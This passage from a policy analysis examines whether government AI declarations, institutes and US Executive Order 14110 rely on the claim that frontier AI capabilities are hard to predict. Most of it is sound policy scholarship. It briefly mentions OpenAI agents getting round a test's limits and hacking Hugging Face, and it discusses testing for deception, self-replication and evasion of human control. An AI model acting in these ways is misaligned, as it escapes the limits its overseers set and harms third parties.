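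In the paragraph before the one on frontier AI, the governments also noted the potential for "unforeseen risks" from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. That capability was already familiar, since people were using AI to fake voices and images in 2023, but nobody can foresee how people will use it or what the fakes will do to elections, courts or trust in the news. A government could therefore know exactly what a model can do and still face unforeseen risks of this kind.

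### Would the undertakings stand without the claim?

The table shows the results of the removal test for the main undertakings in the Declaration. The test here removes the whole sentence about capabilities that are poorly understood and hard to predict.

| What the governments undertook or urged | Reasons that remain | Does it still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on frontier AI, bring in more countries and meet again in 2024 | Many AI risks are international, and the harm could be catastrophic | Yes |
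| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and sustain it as capabilities increase | Fast and uncertain change, rising investment | Yes, but it loses its most direct reason |
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Policymakers need the best available science | Yes, with the same loss |
| Develop risk-based policies in each country, including testing tools and public expertise | Possible serious harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Yes |
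| Hold frontier developers particularly responsible for safety, including through testing | Their systems are unusually powerful and potentially harmful | Yes |
| Encourage openness about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities and effects that may emerge | Known dangers are reason enough to measure and mitigate | Mostly; open-ended monitoring loses support |
| Consider regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation | AI's benefits | Yes; the claim was never a reason for it |

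Every item in the table would still be justified without the claim. The two research undertakings depend on it most, and even they depend more on its first half. If the governments had written only that capabilities are "not fully understood", the case for research would have been just as good. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is some evidence that officials saw it this way. It presents the research network as a response to risks and capabilities that are "not fully understood", and it doesn't use the words "hard to predict".

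The test is also easy to pass because the undertakings are mild. The Declaration uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times in total, its verbs are ones like "resolve" and "encourage", and its only date is the year of the next meeting. Governments could easily accept the sentence about prediction because no duty depended on it. This helps explain how countries as far apart as the United States and China could agree on a technical claim presented without evidence.

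### The roundtable on unpredictable advances

The summit's fullest discussion of prediction took place on the same day in a session called "Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability", chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK government published the main points of this and seven other sessions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). According to its description, the session would cover unpredictable "leaps" as developers rapidly scale up their models, and new forecasting methods. The published summary mentions neither topic, but gives three other reasons to expect surprises, each matching a different meaning of "unforeseen".

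The group said that frontier systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, which is a point about pace. It also said that, as investment rises, people will very likely "continue to be surprised" by abilities that a model's creators neither predicted nor intended. It cited no evidence for this second claim, which is itself a prediction, though a modest one given the previous few years.

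The remaining reason is that users connect models to other systems, in so many possible combinations that the results are hard to anticipate before release. Someone who can attach any selection of 20 tools to a model has 2^20, or just over a million, possible set-ups, and no tester will try them all. Most of those set-ups add nothing dangerous, so testing the likeliest ones will work much better than one might expect from that number. But tests before release will still miss some combinations, even when the developer understands the model itself well. This argument is closely related to the UK paper's best one, that people keep improving models cheaply after training.

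The group then drew firmer conclusions than the Declaration's. It said developers must build and test new frontier models rigorously and "in secure conditions", and must not skip or rush the tests because of the promised benefits. Rigorous testing easily passes the removal test, because anybody worried about known dangers would want it. The case for secure conditions depends more on unpredictability, because testers would have less reason to isolate a model if they knew in advance that it couldn't break into other computers.

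Unpredictability matters most to the group's point about open release, which nobody can undo, as the UK paper had also noted. Developers may learn of a danger only when the model is already on thousands of computers. If they could foresee everything a model would ever be able to do, they could publish the harmless models and keep back the others, and the argument for special caution would apply only where a developer knowingly publishes something dangerous.

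The group made no recommendation, even on open models. It acknowledged that they help research and transparency, and called for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

None of this is binding. The UK government published the session summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not a UK policy document. They list points without recording who made them or who disagreed. Yi Zeng chairing a session doesn't commit China to its conclusions, any more than a British minister chairing another committed Britain to everything in that summary. The summaries are evidence of what some participants thought, while the Declaration is evidence of what every government there would accept.

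The other sessions that day relied much less on surprise. The group on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, argued that existing models could already make cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers. It expected these risks to grow as models improved and spread, so it was predicting growth in a known direction. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired the group on loss of control, which described current systems as relatively easy to control but suggested that future ones might consider actions their developers wouldn't anticipate. This group raised the most drastic measure of the day, a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. Its main reason was that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence, which is a weaker basis than a positive reason to expect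 one. The UK government published summaries of the next day's sessions under the same title, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and none of them mentions surprising capabilities.

### Leaps return, and testing goes ahead without them

The idea of sudden jumps in capability reappeared on 2 November in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government wrote in its own name as chair. The idea had been missing from the text that all the governments agreed a day earlier. According to the summary, participants saw the "potential for leaps in capability" as particularly pressing, along with misuse and loss of control.

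The summary also lists ambitious policies that participants had raised for future meetings, none of which the governments adopted at Bletchley. Some wanted a rule that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it. Others discussed tools for forecasting a model's capabilities before training. Another suggestion was that governments could set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise", based on observable and repeatable measurements. Enforcing a limit on surprises would require someone to write down beforehand what a model should be able to do. OpenAI had done something similar for GPT-4's programming scores.

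A smaller group did agree on testing on 2 November. It included ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies, but not China. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of the session, the participants supported government involvement in testing the next generation of models before and after release. This was the summit's most practical result, alongside the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute and the commissioning of a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio. The participants justified the testing by risks to national security, safety and society. They described evaluation as a complex technical challenge but didn't argue that capabilities are hard to predict, so there is no such claim to which the removal test could apply. They gave no separate reason for testing again after release. The best available reason came from Yi Zeng's session the day before,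 where participants had pointed out that users keep connecting released models to new systems.

### Texts that named the dangers: the G7 and Seoul

Two days before the Declaration, the G7 countries issued voluntary guidance for companies in two documents, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) refers to the need to manage risks and to protect individuals, society and shared principles such as the rule of law.

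All seven G7 countries accepted the Bletchley sentence that week, but neither of the G7's own texts contains a claim that capabilities are hard to predict. The G7 code instead lists dangers for developers to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or sector.

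The omission is notable because the code's measures suit unforeseen capabilities well. The G7 asked developers to test at several checkpoints before and during deployment, to watch for emerging risks after release, and to consider rewarding outsiders and users who discover problems. It also asked them to share information about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", though developers may expect a capability they didn't intend. It justified regular review of the code by the need to respond to a "rapidly evolving technology", which is a reason about pace, not unpredictability. The drafters may have had surprises in mind, but in effect the seven governments applied the removal test: they left out the argument from unpredictability and still agreed on the measures.

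At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments produced three texts, which the Australian government reprints in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annexed statement on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed among the 27.

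None of the three texts repeats the claim about prediction. The ministers again referred to rapid advances in the technology, but they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They intended to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help to non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. Their factors for judging a model's risk included its "foreseeable uses and misuses".

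A threshold of this kind requires somebody to decide in advance which ability would be dangerous, and testers then check whether a model has it. If the tests are good, this works even when a government doesn't know when a model will reach the threshold, but it does not work well for dangerous abilities that nobody listed. The ministers thus replaced a general statement of ignorance with a specific one about a few known fears. This gives testers something to check for but leaves out the surprises that worried Yi Zeng's group.

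The Seoul texts still described gaps in knowledge, but as a shortage of evidence. The ministers acknowledged the need for more empirical data on certain risks, especially from highly capable agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, while also needing to turn their existing understanding into proactive measures. A call for more data supports much the same research as a claim that capabilities are hard to predict. But it suits a government that expects an answer, and it avoids a technical claim that experts might dispute.

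The names of the later summits suggest a move further from the concerns of 2023. The Bletchley meeting was the AI Safety Summit, while France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, around sixty governments, including China and India, backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. A new name or theme is weak evidence that governments changed their minds about prediction, since a government may think capabilities are hard to foresee and still prefer to spend a summit on something else.

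### Texts that kept a version of the claim: the UN experts and China

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published that September by a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, came closest to repeating Bletchley. The experts wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". Like the governments at Bletchley, they attributed poor prediction to poor understanding. But they were writing about AI as a whole, whereas the governments had written about the capabilities of particular highly capable models. The evolution of a whole field also depends on investment, politics and new ideas, so even a perfect understanding of today's systems wouldn't make it predictable.

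The experts used the claim as one of several reasons for governing AI globally. They also argued that AI's raw materials come from around the world, that companies deploy it across borders, that it concentrates power and wealth, and that its harms are likely to spread internationally. These other reasons explain why governance should be global, which unpredictability alone can't do because a country could respond to it with national rules. Global governance therefore passes the removal test. The experts' proposal for an international scientific panel on AI also passes, because they wanted the panel to reduce the information gap between a few rich companies and everyone else as well.

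Uncertainty has more influence elsewhere in the document. The experts called a comprehensive and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. They proposed starting from the people and institutions that AI might harm, such as children, workers or democracies, and asking how to protect them. This is almost the reverse of the G7's method of listing dangerous capabilities, and the case for it would be much weaker if a complete list of risks were possible. A list of capabilities misses whatever its writers didn't think of, but starting from vulnerable groups doesn't tell a developer what to test before releasing a model.

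The experts' own survey gives only moderate support for treating the claim as a priority. In May 2024 they polled 348 AI specialists from 68 countries about harms over the following 18 months. Of these, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, but fewer than half said the same about unintended actions by AI systems. The survey didn't ask whether capabilities are predictable, so a specialist could think they are unpredictable without being concerned about unintended actions in that period. The document's authority is also limited because, unlike the Declaration, it isn't an agreement between states. Its writers served in a personal capacity, and it represents a majority consensus in which no member had to endorse every point.

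Chinese officials kept a different part of the idea. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe the committee as China's most influential AI standards body. Under the heading of explainability, the committee wrote that the opaque inner workings of AI algorithms lead to "unpredictable and untraceable outputs", which make it hard to correct faults or establish who is responsible.

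An output is a single answer or decision, and a capability is something that a model can do in general. People may know that a medical program can diagnose pneumonia but not what it will conclude about the next patient, or why. SAC/TC260 was concerned with unpredictable outputs, which also affect systems that nobody would call frontier AI. It proposed to keep improving the explainability and predictability of AI, including through research on how systems make decisions. The case for this research depends heavily on the claim that outputs are unpredictable, because the main reason left without it would be that models state falsehoods as facts.

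The committee justified its more forceful measures on other grounds. It proposed registering systems that reach a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or are used in particular industries, with the stated aim of preventing abuse. It also warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans, but it attributed this risk to fast development, not poor prediction. To counter this risk, it proposed emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety. Those controls would do little about a system that first escaped human control in a company's research laboratory.

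A year later, the committee came closer to describing AI progress as a surprise. It released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025, and Jiang (2025) reported in *China Daily* that the preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including models with much stronger reasoning. The committee was thus justifying the update by claiming that capabilities had arrived sooner than experts expected. It hardly needed this justification, because it had already written in the first version that AI was changing so rapidly that its control measures would need continuous updating.

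## Which public body was founded to prevent surprise, and what became of that purpose?

On 2 November 2023, the day governments and companies agreed on testing at Bletchley, Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute to carry it out. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as to "minimise surprise", for Britain and for humanity, from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The discussion paper published a week earlier had given unpredictability as one of several reasons for more research, but minimising surprise was now the stated purpose of a public body with staff and a budget.

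The government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 to enable the safe and reliable development and deployment of advanced AI. The institute took over the Taskforce's research team and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The Taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to keep funding the institute at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the need continued.

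### Surprise in the founding paper

In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 shocked Americans but not the engineers who built it, and much of the surprise at ChatGPT was similar. OpenAI had built it from a series of models that developers could already use, but the public hadn't expected a chatbot that anybody could talk to and that worked so well. Of the four meanings of "unforeseen", this is progress that came sooner than people expected, mostly people outside the companies.

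In the introduction, officials went further and called a decade of advances in AI "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". Surprise shows only that people didn't predict something, whereas "unpredictable" means that they couldn't have. The officials offered no evidence for the stronger claim.

The claim appears again in a list of the institute's four testing priorities. Under loss of control, officials warned that the relevant capabilities "may emerge unexpectedly". They planned to test whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene. These tests cover only abilities that people had already thought of, so, like the later Seoul thresholds, they would miss anything that nobody had listed.

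The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, changes the mission from "minimise" surprise to "prevent" it, which no testing body could promise. It is more cautious in justifying the institute's first task, testing the next year's models before their release. It says that the models' capabilities "may not be fully understood", but omits "hard to predict" from the Bletchley sentence.

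### Testing without forecasting

The institute's three functions were to test advanced systems, do basic safety research and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The mission shaped some of this work more than the rest.

Its influence is clearest in two of the research projects that officials suggested. One would study the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate what a system can do. The discussion paper had raised this problem with a footnote that suggested the opposite, and the institute now had a mandate to investigate it. The other would examine emergent capabilities, including how they depend on human selection of training data and on data produced by other AI systems.

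Information exchange also suits the mission. Officials proposed a process for academics and the public to report harms and weaknesses in systems already on the market. These reports could reveal abilities that testers had missed, but only after someone had encountered them.

The founding paper lists forecasting among neither the body's functions nor its suggested projects. A body that wanted to minimise surprise might have published predictions about the next generation of models and then scored them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's programming results. The nearest equivalent in the paper is the hope that tests would "act as an early warning system" for some of the worst risks. Officials planned to shorten the time between an ability appearing and the government learning of it. That is more achievable than foresight, and arguably more useful if new abilities are as hard to predict as claimed,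 but the government could still be surprised by an ability it learned of early.

### What the institute could not do

The UK government limited the institute's powers. The institute isn't a regulator and has no say over whether a company releases a model. It doesn't certify any system as safe, and officials said its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. It shares information with companies on a voluntary basis. Its access to models also depended on companies' goodwill. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

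Unforeseen capabilities are a good reason for refusing to certify models, because no set of tests can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability. Officials admitted that evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do. But unforeseen capabilities don't justify withholding power over releases. If models may be more dangerous than tests suggest, a government has, if anything, more reason to want a way of stopping one. The government gave the institute no such power because of its existing policy of leaving AI to the regulators that already oversaw each industry.

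### The institute without the word "surprise"

Officials gave several reasons besides surprise for creating the institute. They argued that only governments can test for some threats to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. They also said that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and that outsiders couldn't verify the results. The press release describes this as companies "marking their own homework". Either reason would justify a public testing body without any appeal to surprise, and the Taskforce had already been one for months under a mission that didn't mention surprise.

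A public body justified by its expertise in national security would check models for known dangers, such as help with making a nerve agent. One justified by its independence would be an auditor that repeats the companies' tests and reports the results honestly. Neither would have much reason to look for abilities that nobody has listed. An honest auditor would want to know how often its own tests underestimate a model, so research on that question would partly survive, but with less urgency.

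The mission also combines two problems that the Government Office for Science had separated in its annex to the discussion paper: companies' secrecy and their ignorance of what their own models will do. Early access to models is a very good remedy for secrecy, and would be useful even if developers could predict their models perfectly. It helps less with ignorance, because testers who have only a few weeks with a new model may miss what its developers missed. Most of the institute's practical powers address secrecy, although the language about "unexpected advances" is about ignorance.

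### Possible binding rules, February 2024

The government meant the institute's findings to inform regulation. On 6 February 2024, three months after the launch, it explained what that regulation might look like in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2024), its response to a public consultation on a white paper of March 2023. The white paper had proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles. Donelan (2024) told Parliament the same day that AI was a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and that the British market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035.

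The government kept its approach but added "initial thinking" about binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful systems. According to Computer Weekly, it was considering these requirements because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". The law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* interprets the plan as a way of filling gaps in existing law, and notes that the government expected to publish an update by the end of 2024.

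That reason concerns the size of the risk and the weakness of voluntary promises, so it would also apply to a foreseeable danger. But unforeseen capabilities would have been a good argument for the plan. A medical regulator can oversee a diagnostic tool because the tool's purpose is known in advance. If nobody can list what a general-purpose model will be able to do, nobody can say beforehand which industry's regulator should be responsible for it. A rule aimed at the developer avoids that problem.

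### From safety to security

The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, months before their own deadline. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the new Labour technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the change would strengthen protection against threats to national security and crime, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus, and he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all known dangers, so a government can justify testing for them without claiming that AI capabilities are hard to predict.

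The government still cited uncertainty in 2025. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and added: "We do not yet know the full extent of these risks." The uncertainty had shifted from what AI would be able to do, the concern in 2023, to how much harm would follow, which can be unclear even when a model's abilities are well known. In the same statement, also recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle presented dealing with the risks as a condition of the economic growth that ministers wanted from AI.

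Critics saw a narrower and more political body. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its work on bias and free speech to focus on cybersecurity and crime, and linked this to Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris summit declaration. *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from an American research group often critical of large technology companies, took the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. It argued that such systems could themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

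In *Security Matters*, Sims quoted Hogarth's reply that the focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth was half right. In 2023 officials put the risk that AI might help criminals and weapons-makers at the top of their testing priorities, and national security was one of their main reasons for the institute. But one of their four priorities was societal impacts, including bias, discrimination and damage to democracy. The critics were right that societal impacts later received less emphasis, though Computing exaggerated in suggesting that the institute had dropped the risks of AI in general. The AI Security Institute still lists research on how AI might influence people, on society's resilience, and on whether systems can evade control, but it doesn't include bias among its examples.

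### A "scientific understanding" of risk

By late 2026 the AI Security Institute's mission was to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release.

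The work that officials designed to minimise surprise has largely continued without the phrase. The removal test would predict this, since there were enough other reasons for testing. But the old goal was easier to check, because an outsider could in principle count how often a new ability surprised the government. It is hard to say what failure would look like for "scientific understanding", which can always grow.

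The original worry about surprise has returned in a different form. On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Burnham read a passage from it to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In that passage the directors said they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were concerned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, though progress could also slow down. This argument, like the discussion paper's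 version, is more about the pace of progress than the difficulty of foreseeing any one ability.

### The law that did not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not passed such a law, and ministers were giving conflicting signals about whether they wanted one.

Pressure grew that summer after several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as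 unable to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

Its answer on 12 October was to work through an existing bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals, from AI systems that escape human oversight. They would also look at how companies and others could report near misses. Near-miss reporting is the item on the list most relevant to surprise, because it is a way to learn from unanticipated failures before one of them does serious harm.

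Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised that day to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports expert institutions, but the institute, unlike the factory inspectorate, has no law to enforce. Within days the government proposed a clause that might have changed this. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

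On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. That doesn't strictly contradict the October clause, since a minister can hold a power to test without requiring every company to submit to it, but the two are hard to present as one policy. Burnham preferred an international approach and wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

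Constantin adds that officials feared a new regulator could lead American companies to end the institute's early access to their models. Companies can do this because the 2023 design made access voluntary. Ministers created the institute so that new models wouldn't catch them off guard, but keeping its access has become a reason to avoid regulating the companies that build those models. The fear is reasonable but untested. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. A law of that kind would make testing a condition of selling to British customers, so companies that refused would lose that market.

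## Did US Executive Order 14110 rest on unforeseen capabilities?

Britain's institute could test a model only if the developer agreed, whereas in the United States, Executive Order 14110 made some reporting compulsory. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before his government joined the Bletchley Declaration, which states that frontier AI's capabilities are "hard to predict". The order contains no such statement, but several of its provisions make most sense if something like it is true.

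### The reasons Biden stated

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers visas, copyright, housing and health care as well as safety. Biden began with harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and threats to national security. He then wrote that the "rapid speed" at which capabilities were advancing compelled the United States to lead. This argument is about the pace of progress and doesn't imply that the capabilities were unforeseen.

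Biden's first policy principle, that AI must be safe and secure, comes closest to a claim about predicting capabilities. Under it, he told agencies to address the most pressing security risks, in areas such as biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity". He treated opacity and complexity as difficulties for officials to work around, and didn't infer from them, as the governments at Bletchley did, that capabilities are hard to predict.

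The word "unforeseen" occurs once in the order's thirteen sections, in the definition of red-teaming, which lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws that testers try to find. A behaviour can be unforeseen without being a new capability, as when a customer-service chatbot starts insulting people. The order's other words about prediction are "predictability", in the definition of privacy-enhancing technology, and "forecasting", in passages on software that tries to predict crime.

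### Duties that apply before anyone knows what a model can do

The order's strongest demands on companies concern "dual-use foundation models". These models have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work in many contexts, and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

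The definition also covers a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, and a model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities. Someone who removes a safeguard recovers an ability the developer may already have known about. Someone who fine-tunes a model on new data may bring out an ability nobody had noticed, and only the second case involves an unforeseen capability. To apply the definition to that case, a company would have to predict what strangers could add to its model.

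Executive Order 14110 required reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential" dual-use foundation model, even if the company had not yet determined whether the model qualified. Companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests for help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

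Biden told the commerce secretary to define which models the duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

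Before training a model, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, but not which skills will result. A compute threshold therefore let the government impose a duty before anyone could apply the order's definition. The government needed a stand-in such as compute largely because developers couldn't predict what a model would do. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, which has more to do with a known danger, since officials can guess what kind of harm to look for in a model trained mostly on genetic sequences.

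One provision turned the threshold into a legal presumption. It concerned foreign customers who rented computing power from American cloud companies to train large models. Biden asked the commerce secretary to determine which models have "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the secretary did so, any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a large enough cluster was presumed to have such capabilities, even without evidence.

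The order never states the claim about unforeseen capabilities, so the removal test has to be applied instead to the assumption that nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

| Measure | Reasons that remain | Does it still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Report red-team results | Named threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Report how the company protects the model's parameters | Theft by sophisticated attackers | Yes |
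| Report planned training | Security has to be in place before a run starts | Yes, with less need to hear about every large run |
| Cover every model above a compute threshold | Officials can check compute more easily than ability | Partly; a narrower rule would be possible |
| Make cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | A declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks | Yes |
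| Build government tools to test for nuclear, chemical and biological threats | Named threats | Yes |

The decision to cover every very large model depends most on the assumption that developers can't reliably foresee a model's abilities. If they could, Biden could have asked them to report only the models they expected to be dangerous. Officials might still have preferred a threshold based on the size of the training run, because a company has an incentive to describe its own model as harmless and would find it harder to disguise a huge training run. So the assumption affects which companies have to report, and how early, more than whether there should be reports.

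Another instruction depends on some prediction being possible. Biden gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan new tools for evaluating models, which had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI systems' capabilities. Testers can do this only if current trends continue for a while. This is consistent with the compute threshold, because someone can reasonably expect a model that explains published laboratory methods to get better at it without being able to say which new skills the next model will have. The instruction also lists the threats to test for, so it relies on extending known abilities in known directions.

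### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply what national defence requires. The act also gives the government broad power to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including to study whether industry can support national defence.

The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, but reports required under the act must still serve that purpose. Uncertainty about what AI models will be able to do is not part of the definition, and a reporting duty based on it alone would have been much easier to challenge in court. Biden therefore wrote that the reports would help ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including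 for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The provisions on foreign cloud customers rely instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

This may explain why the claim is missing from the reporting provisions, where lawyers had good reason to keep to the language of defence. It doesn't explain why the claim is missing from the opening sections, which set out general policy. Biden could have included there the claim his government accepted at Bletchley two days later. The claim would also have supported the reporting duty, which was a way for the government to gather information.

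### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, and proposed a permanent system in September. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) announced the proposal as an amendment to its regulations on "Industrial Base Surveys", which ordinarily cover matters such as production and supply chains.

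The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require a company to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

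Most of the bureau's argument is about supply and depends on no worry beyond a shortage of good models. It said that arms manufacturers were using AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, and that security companies were using it to respond faster to cyberattacks. More powerful models could improve these products further, and other countries were also developing them. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models to decide whether to stimulate their development.

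The bureau's safety concern was mainly reliability. It warned that products containing these models "may operate in unpredictable or unreliable ways" and cause dangerous accidents, which would make them hard to use in defence. Like China's standards committee in the same month, the bureau meant unpredictable outputs, not unforeseen capabilities.

The bureau turned to dangerous capabilities in its last main reason, that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons. It wanted to know about any dangerous capabilities that developers "have identified". These reports would narrow the gap between what companies and the government know, but officials would learn little about capabilities the companies had missed, except indirectly, from how thoroughly each company tested. Even here, the bureau gave a purpose that fits the Defense Production Act, since the information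 would help it decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract the dangers.

The proposed rule is therefore no more explicit than the order about unforeseen capabilities, and it passes the removal test easily. But the bureau's military examples came from existing AI systems, while the rule was aimed at models that mostly didn't exist yet. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It could have connected its examples to the rule by arguing what future models might be able to do, but it offered only the general expectation that future models would be better.

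The rule also gave little effect to the phrase "could be easily modified". The bureau defined training to include fine-tuning, but its trigger was a single run of more than 10^26 operations. Even a fine-tuning run that used 1% of the original run's compute, more than Davidson and colleagues found to be typical, would cross that threshold only if the original run had used more than 10^28 operations.

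### Open models and the case for waiting

Biden also asked for advice on models whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its answer, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report discusses unpredictability more openly than the other American documents do.

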